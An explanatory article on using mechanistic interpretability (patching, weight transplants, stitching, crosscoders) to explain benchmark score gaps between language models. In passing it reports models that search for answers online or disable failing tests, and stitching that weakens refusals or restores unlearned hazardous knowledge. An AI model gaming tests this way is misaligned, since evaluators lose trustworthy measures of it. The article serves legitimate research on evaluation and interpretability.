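# Explaining Benchmark Score Gaps Between AI Models by Their Internal Mechanisms

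## What is a benchmark score gap, and what would explain it mechanistically?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. An evaluator scores a language model (a neural network that generates text) by running it on every item and averaging the grades. The score gap between two models is the difference between their scores on the same benchmark. These gaps influence which models companies deploy and which results researchers publish.

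A score gap between two models does not show why one scored higher. The higher-scoring model may be better at the subject, its training data may have contained the questions, or it may end its answers in a form that the grading program recognises. One way to find out is to look inside the two networks. A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations, and anyone with its files can read and change the intermediate numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces its modern form to work on image-recognition networks, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying its methods to language models with billions of parameters. In this field, a mechanism is a set of identifiable parts of a network together with the computation they carry out to produce a behaviour. Explaining a score gap mechanistically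 means identifying the parts that differ between the two models and showing that this difference produces the extra correct answers.

### How a score is made

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, has one of the simplest evaluation procedures in common use. The evaluator inserts each question and its four options into a prompt template that contains instructions. The model then generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. A program then finds the final answer letter in the response, compares it with the answer key, and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The score is the mean of these 198 values.

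Evaluators make choices at every step. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond that use four different prompts and three different default temperatures. When Epoch AI varied these settings for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance alone could produce a spread that large.

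Harder benchmarks require more software around the model, which can also affect the score. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming tasks from real software projects, and its grader runs tests on the code the model wrote. The model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns their results. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. Some hosting companies also cut responses short, so the grader finds no final answer.

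A score therefore describes a model together with a test procedure. Comparing two models does not require every part of that procedure to be identical. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, recommends the same grading for every model but leaves the prompt open. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, giving both the same prompt is a poor test when it suits one and confuses the other.

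### Six causes of the same gap

A gap of four points could have any of these origins:

- **Ability.** The stronger model can carry out a computation that the weaker one cannot.
- **Elicitation.** Both models have the ability, and the prompt or the settings bring it out in only one of them.
- **Format.** The weaker model reaches the right answer and writes it in a form that the extraction program misses.
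- **Contamination.** The stronger model's training data contained the benchmark's questions or answers.
- **Shortcut.** The stronger model exploits some regularity or loophole of this benchmark that yields correct grades without the skill.
- **Chance.** The stronger model had the luckier draw of questions, or of its own random answers.

The NAAIMES guide lists practical versions of most of these causes, including abilities that a model does not show under default settings, scores inflated by training on benchmark contents, formatting errors, and models that search for the answers online or disable a failing test. Several causes can act at once and interact.

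Finding a mechanism behind a score gap does not by itself show that the gap reflects ability, because contamination and shortcuts have mechanisms too. A network recalls a memorised answer through particular parts, and a researcher could find those parts, transplant them into the weaker model and raise its score. If a gap is due to chance, there may be no mechanism to find, so it makes sense to check for chance before examining the networks' internals.

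### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. Model A gets 350 right (70%) and model B gets 370 right (74%). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Each score then estimates how the model would do on the whole pool, and its standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. For answers graded 0 or 1, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. That gives 2.05 percentage points for A and 1.96 for B.

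If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.05² + 1.96²), or about 2.8 points. The 4-point gap would then be only 1.4 standard errors. Its 95% interval would run from −1.6 to +9.6 points, so A could still be the better model.

But A and B answered the same questions, and that is usable information. Suppose their answers fall out like this:

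| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 330 | 20 | 350 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| **Total** | 370 | 130 | 500 |

A paired comparison takes the difference between the models' scores on each question. The difference is +1 on the 40 questions that only B got right, −1 on the 20 that only A got right, and 0 on the other 440. The mean is 20/500, the same 4 points as before. The variance is 60/500 − 0.04² = 0.1184, so the standard error is √(0.1184/500), or about 1.5 points. The gap is now 2.6 standard errors, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.0 points. The conclusion has changed even though the models and scores are the same, because most questions were easy for both models or hard for both, and pairing removes that shared variation.

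The table also shows that the gap comes entirely from the 60 questions on which the models disagree, because the other 440 affect both scores equally. An explanation of the gap has to account for both the 40 questions B wins and the 20 it loses. Accounting only for the wins would predict a gap of 8 points, twice the real one.

Some of those 60 disagreements are noise, however, because a model that samples its answers may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions, across more than 100,000 pairs of models. The noise from re-sampling answers was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from re-sampling.

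The remedy is to collect several answers per question and compare success rates. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single answers reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging reduce this to 2 to 4 points. Averaging also helps researchers who study mechanisms to identify the questions on which one model reliably fails and the other reliably succeeds. With only one answer per question, they might look for the internal cause of a failure that happened by chance.

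Wang also gives the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is roughly the standard error of one model's score. In the example, that would be about 2 points, which corresponds to about 105 disagreements, while A and B have only 60. A and B are therefore more alike than two typical models. They look more like a model and a fine-tuned version of it, which is a copy given some further training.

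Even the paired figure can understate the uncertainty. Questions about the same reading passage are not independent, and Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a benchmark with such questions, was three times the naive one. The choice of prompt adds further uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard error on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 57% smaller than one that also included variation from the prompt and from the model under test. That figure applies to a single score. When two models get the same prompt, part of its effect should cancel in the difference between their scores, but a prompt that suits one model better will still bias the comparison.

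### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. At each token's position, the network keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from this stream and adds its output back to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means the token is more probable.

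*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simplified, hypothetical example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one unit in an MLP layer turns the combination of the two words into a high logit for "Prize". Real mechanisms are much messier but have this general structure.

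Activations are the numbers at any point inside a network. A single activation rarely stands for anything a person could name, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each appear to stand for one concept or function. A network seems to represent more features than it has units by using directions that overlap. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this the superposition hypothesis, and it is why researchers need a special tool to separate features.

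That tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation a as a list f of latents, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(E·a + b)

â = D·f + c

Here E and D are matrices that the autoencoder learns, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

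where dᵢ, the i-th column of D, is the direction that belongs to latent i. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each dᵢ is a candidate feature, and a researcher guesses its meaning from the texts on which its latent is active. A crosscoder applies the same idea to two models that share one dictionary of latents.

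Good reconstruction is limited evidence because an SAE supplies one set of directions that fits the data, and other sets might fit equally well, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream while the model generates text. It is often the average difference between activations on two kinds of text. If the direction represents refusal, adding it makes the model start to refuse harmless requests. A steering vector could also raise a benchmark score, and researchers would then need to find out what it had added.

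### Patching and the gap recovered

Patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard version, which needs one model and three runs. In the first run, the researcher gives the model a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt, but overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

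To measure how much it matters, Zhang and Nanda take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run. They divide the improvement from the second run to the third by the distance between the second run and the first. The result is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean behaviour.

Restoring a behaviour by patching clean activations into the corrupted run shows that those activations are sufficient for it, while breaking the behaviour by patching corrupted activations into the clean run shows that the activations they replaced are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Some models have backup heads, which stay inactive until another head fails and then take over its function. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked much less important than it was.

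The same fraction carries over from two prompts to two models. The weaker model's score becomes the floor and the stronger model's the ceiling:

gap recovered = (patched score − weaker score) / (stronger score − weaker score)

The patched score is the weaker model's score after the researcher adds the proposed cause to it, which can be a set of activations, some weights or a steering vector. If a patch from B raises A's score from 70% to 73%, it recovers 3 of the 4 points between them, or 75% of the gap.

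The fraction of the gap recovered can mislead in two ways. First, the gap itself is uncertain. In the example, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points, so an improvement of exactly 3 points might be 43% of the gap or three times the gap. The more serious problem is that the formula uses only total scores. Suppose the patch corrects none of the 40 questions that only B answered correctly, but corrects 15 of the 110 that both models failed. A's score still rises to 73% and the gap recovered is still 75%, but the patch explains none of the difference between A and B. A convincing result has to show that the patch corrects A's answers on the questions that only B had answered correctly.

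The formula and the paired comparison apply to any two models, but patching between models works for fewer pairs. Models from different families usually have residual streams of different sizes, and even when the sizes match, there is no reason to expect a direction that represents negation in one model to represent it in the other. Models with a common ancestor mostly avoid this problem because they start from the same weights. Outsiders cannot patch a model at all if its developer only lets them send and receive text.

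### Three strengths of claim

Explanations of a score gap vary in strength. The weakest kind identifies an internal difference that accompanies the gap. For example, a probe (a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations) might recover the correct answer from B's middle layers but not from A's. A stronger claim is that changing some component changes the score. The strongest kind explains what the component computes and why that computation produces the right answers. It should also predict untested results, such as which questions on a new benchmark the stronger model will do better on.

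Joshi and colleagues distinguish these using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is refusal. If certain activations predict when a model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is readable at that layer, but not that the layer produces it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim an effect under the tested conditions, but can't call this *the* refusal mechanism or expect the effect to hold for new kinds of prompt. The top rung concerns what the model would have done on one particular prompt had an activation been different, and Joshi and colleagues consider most such claims unverifiable at present. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The same rule applies to an account of a computation, although such an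 account is not quite the same as a counterfactual claim.

A probe may read a concept accurately from a direction in a model, but the inference that this direction affects the model's behaviour fails fairly often. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which the probe was accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

The step from the second to the third is easier to overlook, because changing a score on demand looks so much like explaining it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can mislead. A researcher patches along a single direction and the output changes as hoped, but that direction may be a blend of two unrelated ones. Activations differ between the two prompts along the first, but no later layer responds to the difference. Later layers do respond to the second, but the model doesn't normally use it. The patch turns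 the difference along the first into a change along the second, which affects the output through a pathway the unpatched model never uses. A more ordinary version of this mistake can occur with score gaps. A patch that only makes the weaker model finish with a clean "Answer: C" would recover part of a gap, and a researcher who looked only at the score might report that the patch had transferred reasoning ability.

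### Where "model diffing" came from

Much of the work on differences between models is called model diffing. The term comes from programming, where a diff is a list of the lines that changed between two versions of a file. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group under Chris Olah, in 2018. Hubinger (2019) gives an early public description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, presenting it as a way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts so that an overseer could follow how a model changes during training. The motive was safety auditing. Programmers review a new version of a program by reading what changed, and the team hoped that people could review a new model the same way, without starting from scratch.

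The term now has a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense, recorded on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this research appears, is the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for differences in behaviour, particularly those that standard evaluations miss because nobody designed a test for them.

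That original purpose fits score gaps imperfectly. An auditor wants to know about every change, especially unexpected ones. Someone explaining a score gap already knows which behaviour differs, and most of the changes between the two models may be irrelevant to it. A diff can supply candidate explanations, but each one then has to pass a test on the questions that the two models answer differently.

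## Can a gap be located by moving activations or weights between models?

Researchers can test which differences between two models affect a benchmark score by copying an activation or a set of weights from the stronger model into the weaker one and running the benchmark again. The model that supplies the activation or weights is called the donor, and the model that gets them is called the receiver.

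### Copying an activation across

Ordinary patching runs one model on two prompts. Cross-model activation patching runs two models on the same prompt:

1. Run the donor on a question and save the output of one component, such as an attention head, at one token position.
2. Run the receiver on the same question, but overwrite that component's output at that position with the saved one.
3. Let the receiver's remaining layers compute the answer, and grade it.
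4. Repeat for all the questions and compare the new score with the normal scores of both models.

The comparison gives the gap recovered for that component, and repeating the procedure for other components shows which of them can carry the improvement.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to explain a gap between the base model Llama-7B and Goat-7B, a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic. Goat-7B scored 82% on entity tracking and Llama-7B scored 66%, even though the task involves no arithmetic. The model reads where seven objects are ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". With 500 test items, the 16-point gap is almost six standard errors even without pairing the models' results by item, so it is very unlikely to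 be due to chance.

Prakash and colleagues first worked out how Llama-7B does the task. They found 72 attention heads that reproduced its full 66% when every other head was held at its average output. These heads form four groups that act in sequence:

- **Structure Reader** heads collect information about the part of the text where the queried box first appeared.
- **Position Detector** heads pick out where the right object stands in the list.
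- **Position Transmitter** heads carry that position to the last token.
- **Value Fetcher** heads use the position to attend to the object and copy its name into the answer.

Causal tests supported three of these roles but did not establish what the Structure Readers do, so their name is based on which tokens they attend to. In Goat-7B, the same 72 heads scored 73% on their own. A new search in that model found 175 heads doing the same jobs, roughly a superset of the original 72. Fine-tuning had apparently enlarged a mechanism that the base model already had.

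The researchers then patched each group's output from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. Patching the Position Transmitter heads closed a substantial part of the gap, and patching the Value Fetcher heads alone closed all of it. A second arithmetic-tuned copy of Llama-7B gave the same result.

The experiment shows that the gap passes through the Value Fetchers, but not that these heads are themselves better in Goat-7B. They are the last step in the chain, so their output already reflects everything that Goat-7B's earlier layers did, and copying it would close the gap even if all the improvement came from earlier in the chain. The result for the Position Transmitters suggests that some of the improvement does come from there, because Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers did better when they received Goat-7B's position information.

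### Moving weights instead

Suppose fine-tuning changes only one early layer, and a later head copies that layer's output to the final token. The head's weights are identical in both models, but its activations differ, and patching them transfers the improvement. Activations can therefore matter a great deal in a component that fine-tuning did not change.

Moving the component's weights avoids this. The receiver then runs normally, and the transplanted component computes its output from the receiver's own earlier activations. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) applies both operations to early and late checkpoints of a model in training. Copying a head's output tests whether that output is sufficient on the given prompts, while copying its weights tests whether what the head has learned is sufficient inside the early network. Copying the weights turned a negative logit difference positive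 in every early checkpoint tested.

Weight transplants have a longer history. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) defined a graft as

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

where θ stands for all of a model's weights, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and γ is a list of ones and zeros that selects which weights come from the fine-tuned model. The aim was to find a very small selection that kept the fine-tuned performance. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) made the swap at chosen tokens only, so that a component could use its fine-tuned weights on one word and its original weights on the next.

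*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a systematic search and tried it on instruction-following tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or entirely in capital letters. The donor was an instruction-tuned model, and the receiver was its base model.

Running the whole benchmark after every swap would be slow, and small changes in a long answer could hide the effect, so they used an internal measure in place of the score. They took prompts with an instruction and the same prompts without it, and averaged the difference in the tuned model's residual stream at one layer. The result is a direction v that represents the instruction. For a model M and a prompt x, F(M, x) is the similarity between the model's activation at that layer and v. The effect of swapping in the weights of one component c is

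E(c) = average over x of [F(base with c from tuned, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)]

This has the same form as the gap recovered, with closeness to v in the place of the benchmark score.

A component here is one attention head or one unit of an MLP layer, and a model has so many units that testing each one takes too long. The first-order approximation replaces the numerator with

Σ Δθₚ · ∂F/∂θₚ

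where the sum runs over the component's weights, Δθₚ is how much fine-tuning changed weight p, and ∂F/∂θₚ is how sensitive F is to that weight in the base model. The gradients for all components come from the same calculation, so no swaps are needed. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, the exact search over MLP units took about 20 days of computing and the approximation took 28 seconds.

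The shortcut approximates each weight's effect as linear, but fine-tuning may have changed the weights too much for that to be accurate. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 80% of the 1,000 units ranked highest by the approximation were also in the exact top 1,000, compared with only 49% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues therefore use the approximation to pick candidates, which they confirm with real swaps.

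On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest, while Weight Patching favoured MLP units in the early layers. Disabling a few of the top heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but putting the tuned versions of those heads into the base model restored little of it. Disabling the early MLP units also made the tuned model much worse, and putting their tuned versions into the base model improved it greatly. The heads seem to gather and forward a signal that the early units create, which would explain why the two methods disagree. When Sun and colleagues traced backwards from the 20 top-ranked heads, they found many of the same early units, with an average overlap of about 35% per head and 54% for the best-matching head.

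On the benchmark, moving only the top 5% of heads and MLP units recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following gap, and components chosen by Weight Patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. The units were partly specific to each task, since those found for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction.

These results cover six IFEval tasks. Sun and colleagues left out the others because the direction v was too weak to use, so the method has been tried only on tasks with a clear internal signal. IFEval also tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of an answer, and following them may well involve a simpler mechanism than solving a hard problem.

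The Weight Patching experiments with merged models show why recovered scores should be interpreted cautiously. A blend of an instruction-tuned and a code-tuned model, weighted by the Weight Patching results, scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 23.6% for the base model and 35.5% for the instruction-tuned model. By the usual formula, the blend recovered about 255% of the gap. The instruction-tuned model's advantage alone can't explain this result, because the blend scored far higher than that model.

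### Transplanting layers on mathematics benchmarks

Few transplant experiments use benchmarks that developers report. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, moved blocks of neighbouring layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned ones, without further training. They studied six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, and the models in each set shared an ancestor.

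To choose the layers, they borrowed a method from brain imaging. They measured the similarity between activations at different points of a network, reduced these similarities to one coordinate per layer, and looked for the layers whose coordinate had shifted most between the base model and the reasoning-trained model. The selected blocks made up 15% to 35% of the layers. The shift in a layer's coordinate was almost uncorrelated with the change in its weights, so the selected layers were not simply those whose weights had changed most.

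Average accuracy across the six receivers rose by 3.2 points on MATH-87, the 87 mathematics problems used to choose the layers. It rose by 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025, two sets of competition problems. Donor blocks of the same size that did not overlap with the selected block lowered accuracy on average, which rules out the possibility that any piece of a reasoning model would help.

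Lee and colleagues also tracked individual problems. After receiving the selected block, the receivers still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, and solved 18.1% of those they had failed. For blocks elsewhere, the figures were 82.2% and 10.0%. Even with the best block, then, a net gain of a few points came with new errors on 8.1% of the problems the receivers had previously solved.

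But a gain from a transplant doesn't necessarily explain a gap. On 413 further problems not used to choose the layers, two of the six reasoning-trained donors scored lower than their receivers. In one of these two cases, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral models, the transplant still raised the receiver's score, even though the donor had no advantage to transfer. Some mixed networks also had strengths of their own, solving problems that the donor had failed.

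Longer answers could also explain the gains, since both reasoning training and the transplants made models write longer solutions. Lee and colleagues tested this by forcing five unmodified receivers to keep writing whenever they stopped early. On AIME, the transplants beat forced writing in four receivers, and the fifth scored near zero in every condition. On MATH-87, however, the shorter of the two forced lengths beat the transplant in two receivers. Length alone does not explain the gains, but it could explain part of them in some models.

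### Finding the gap without understanding it

If researchers know how a model represents the quantities in a task, they can transplant just that representation. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using Llama-3.1-8B and questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The model answered correctly whenever the month number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but its accuracy over all 1,074 questions was 36.3%.

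Earlier work had found that this model represents numbers as positions on circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 all sit at the same point, and circles with other periods help tell them apart. The coordinates on these circles are called Fourier coordinates. In the untuned model, the points are spread around their ideal positions.

Todd and colleagues trained two improved versions with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights and keeps the original weights fixed. They trained one version on the right answers, and it reached 71.9%. They trained the other without using any answers, only pulling the activations for the month and the offset towards their ideal places on the circles, and it reached 73.3%. The circles became sharper in both versions.

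One experiment tested whether blurred circles cause the untuned model to fail and sharp ones allow the tuned models to succeed. Copying the month and offset coordinates from a tuned model into the untuned one at layer 18, where earlier work had located the addition, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Replacing random directions had about the same effect.

They then looked for the directions along which the two models' activations differed most, regardless of what those directions meant. Patching along these directions worked very well. The table gives the results for the version that never saw an answer. The gap recovered is calculated from the accuracies.

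| Copied into the untuned model at layer 18 | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 0% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% | 2% |
| Fourier coordinates for month and offset | 37.3% | 3% |
| Largest difference direction | 49.2% | 35% |
| 16 largest difference directions | 68.9% | 88% |
| 64 largest difference directions | 73.0% | 99% |
| Score of the tuned model itself | 73.3% | 100% |

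For the version trained on answers, patching 16 directions gave a score of 65.5%, which recovers 82% of the gap. Todd and colleagues describe the two results as recovering about 91–94% of the fine-tuned models' performance, which is the patched score divided by the fine-tuned score. The share of the gap recovered is more informative, because the untuned model already reaches about half of the fine-tuned performance without any patching.

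The added weights were in a single early layer (layer 3 or 4, depending on the version), and a few dozen directions at layer 18 carried nearly all of the benefit. These findings located the gap precisely but did not explain why the tuned models were better. The high recovery is not very surprising, since the layers after 18 had the same weights in both models and would be expected to process the same input similarly.

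To explain this result, Todd and colleagues ran a separate experiment. For each possible sum of month and offset, they averaged the tuned model's activations along the 16 directions over all questions with that sum, then patched in the average. Accuracy reached 60.5% for the version in the table and 62.9% for the other, compared with 22.2% and 38.5% when the averages were based on the offset alone. The directions therefore seem to carry mainly a cleaner version of the sum. Sharpening the circles for month and offset during training apparently led the model to compute a better sum, which it stored outside those circles.

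The original account was useful, since training towards the ideal circles worked and training towards circles in random directions made the model worse, but it was wrong about which activations were responsible for the gain. A second task, predicting where each line would break in text with a fixed line width, gave a similar result. The model's predictions were off by 13.5 characters on average. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 4.6 or 7.3 characters, depending on the version, but copying over the known representation of the character count reduced it only to 12.9.

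### Where fine-tuned behaviour arises

A larger transplant replaces the whole residual stream at one layer, for every token, which is equivalent to joining the donor's early layers to the receiver's late layers. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) call this activation stitching in *Representational Inertia*. They mostly used it to put a base model's activations into its fine-tuned copy, the opposite direction from the experiments above.

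The fine-tuned models tended to revert to the base model's behaviour, even when many fine-tuned layers still ran after the stitch. Most of the six models tested refused fewer harmful requests as the stitch moved deeper. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday scenarios, fell by almost half. Random changes of the same size left refusal intact, so the drop in refusals depended on the content of the base activations. About half of Llama-2-7B's answers were unusable when the stitch was more than 30% of the way through the network, so its results are less certain than those of the other models.

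Removing a behaviour in this way doesn't show where it is, because the late layers might contain part of the mechanism but need a particular input to use it. Sharma and Trivedi therefore also tested the other direction, feeding the output of the fine-tuned early layers into the base model's late layers. For refusal in two models, both directions gave similar depths, which suggests that training had put the behaviour in the early and middle layers. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the two directions gave conflicting locations in two models. Base activations removed the fine-tuned behaviour, but no number of fine-tuned early layers fully installed it in the base model.

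The depth also depends on how the model was trained. In Llama-3.1-8B, the behaviour learned from refusal training survived stitching 10 to 19 layers deeper when training updated all weights than when it used LoRA on the same data. A location found in one fine-tuned model may not apply to another with the same score.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) separated reading the prompt from writing the answer. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each token in a KV cache, which its attention heads use when they process later tokens. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 12 tasks. They then had the original model write the answer using the fine-tuned model's cache of the prompt, and also did the reverse. In some runs, the model that supplied the prompt cache also supplied the cache for the answer tokens.

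Response habits, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, generally moved with the cache. Broader dispositions such as sycophancy also moved substantially. Trained skills mostly did not. The original model still could not parse sentences into a formal structure, and it only partly gained the ability to write out the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words. These skills seem to depend on the fine-tuned weights while the model is writing.

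This could help separate the causes of a score gap. If the stronger model's cache for the prompt is enough to raise the weaker model's score, the gap may come more from how the model approaches the question, including the form of its answer, than from a skill it uses while solving it. But this rule is far from reliable. Extracting records into JSON, a strict data format, behaved like a skill, although much of that task is formatting. The fine-tuned models also relied less on their caches when learning rates were higher or when training updated all the weights.

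The effect was concentrated in a few tokens, especially in the system prompt and in the template markers around the user's message. These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning may have stored a general instruction there.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar pattern when comparing how base models and their post-trained versions judge whether statements containing a negation are true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model's activations, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed that. The weights responsible were in the middle layers, while the activations that transferred the improvement were at the tokens after the statement, from about halfway through the network. Post-training made answers worse on average when the models judged whether a human or an AI had written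 a German text. In the two models that Laubrock could follow through training, the weights responsible for this change were in the early layers, and the activations that transferred it were again at later tokens. As with instruction following, weights and activations gave different locations.

Some claims of a single location rest on much less evidence. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched whole layers from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into its base model and found that the effect centred on layer 8 of 16. The study used one pair of models and 80 pairs of responses, and it measured how much more probability the model assigned to the response people preferred, rather than a benchmark score. The small effect of the late layers is also puzzling. If the patch replaced the entire residual stream, a patch near the end should have almost reproduced the tuned model,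 so the much larger effect in the middle may come partly from mixing the two networks.

### Which gaps these methods can reach

All of these experiments used models with a common ancestor. Weight transplants also need the two models to have the same architecture. Even a common ancestor does not guarantee that activations will transfer. Goat-7B's activations worked in Llama-7B, but Prakash and colleagues noted that Goat-7B could in principle have encoded its information in a completely different way. Sharma and Trivedi leave open whether stitching would work outside a single line of descent.

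A learned translation between two models' activations might make patching possible for separately trained models. But a translator with enough capacity could perform some of the computation itself, and its contribution would look like a transfer from the donor. For now, these methods can explain little about why a Llama model and a Qwen model score differently.

The tasks are also much simpler than most benchmarks. Entity tracking and month arithmetic have one-word answers, so one patch at one position can affect the whole answer. A competition problem or a programming task may take thousands of tokens, and the model can make a mistake at any step and correct it later. The layer transplants by Lee and colleagues did raise scores on benchmarks of this kind by a few points, but they were less precise because they moved at least 15% of the network at once.

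Even with better tools, patching results would be hard to interpret because a donor's activations can contain the answer itself. Sharma and Trivedi had this problem with models trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. Stitching in the original model's activations brought the correct answers back, but the original model may have supplied them. To show that the retrained models still held some of the knowledge, they needed a direction computed from those models alone. The same doubt applies to any patch that raises a weaker model's score, because the donor may have passed on an answer it had already computed or memorised.

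## Can comparing the features inside two models explain why one scores higher?

Patching can show where in a model a score gap arises without showing what the transplanted activations represent, as in the month-arithmetic experiment. In feature comparison, researchers first list the concepts that two models seem to represent, then look for concepts that only the higher-scoring model has or that it uses differently. Their main tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once.

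### How a crosscoder compares two models

To train a crosscoder, researchers run models A and B on the same text and record the residual stream of each at one layer, usually near the middle. Every token then has a pair of activations, a_A and a_B. The crosscoder encodes the pair as a single list f of latents and rebuilds each activation from that list:

f = ReLU(E_A·a_A + E_B·a_B + b)

â_A = D_A·f + c_A

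â_B = D_B·f + c_B

The symbols mean the same as in an ordinary SAE, with a separate encoder E, decoder D and offset c for each model. A latent has one activation per token but two decoder vectors, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, which give its direction in each model. Training minimises

‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The loss has the same two parts as that of an ordinary SAE, except that the penalty on an active latent now depends on the lengths, or norms, of both its decoder vectors. If a concept exists only in B, a decoder vector for A would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative norm difference uses this to sort the latents:

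Δᵢ = ½ · [1 + (‖dᵢᴮ‖ − ‖dᵢᴬ‖) / max(‖dᵢᴬ‖, ‖dᵢᴮ‖)]

A latent with Δ near 0 belongs to A, one near 1 belongs to B, and one near 0.5 has vectors of similar length in both. For example, vector lengths of 0.2 in A and 1.0 in B give a Δ of 0.9.

Lindsey and colleagues tried this on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and the base model it came from. Using a dictionary of one million latents, they found three clear clusters: a very large one shared by both models, and one specific to each model, with between four and five thousand latents. They couldn't immediately make sense of most of the model-specific latents. The two models' decoder vectors pointed in almost the same direction for nearly all the shared latents, but were unrelated or even opposed for a few thousand. This may mean that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

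### Latents that only look model-specific

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this makes model-specific latents appear, and that a penalty on the combined length does not produce them. However, adding the lengths separately can also produce false model-specific latents. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this happens.

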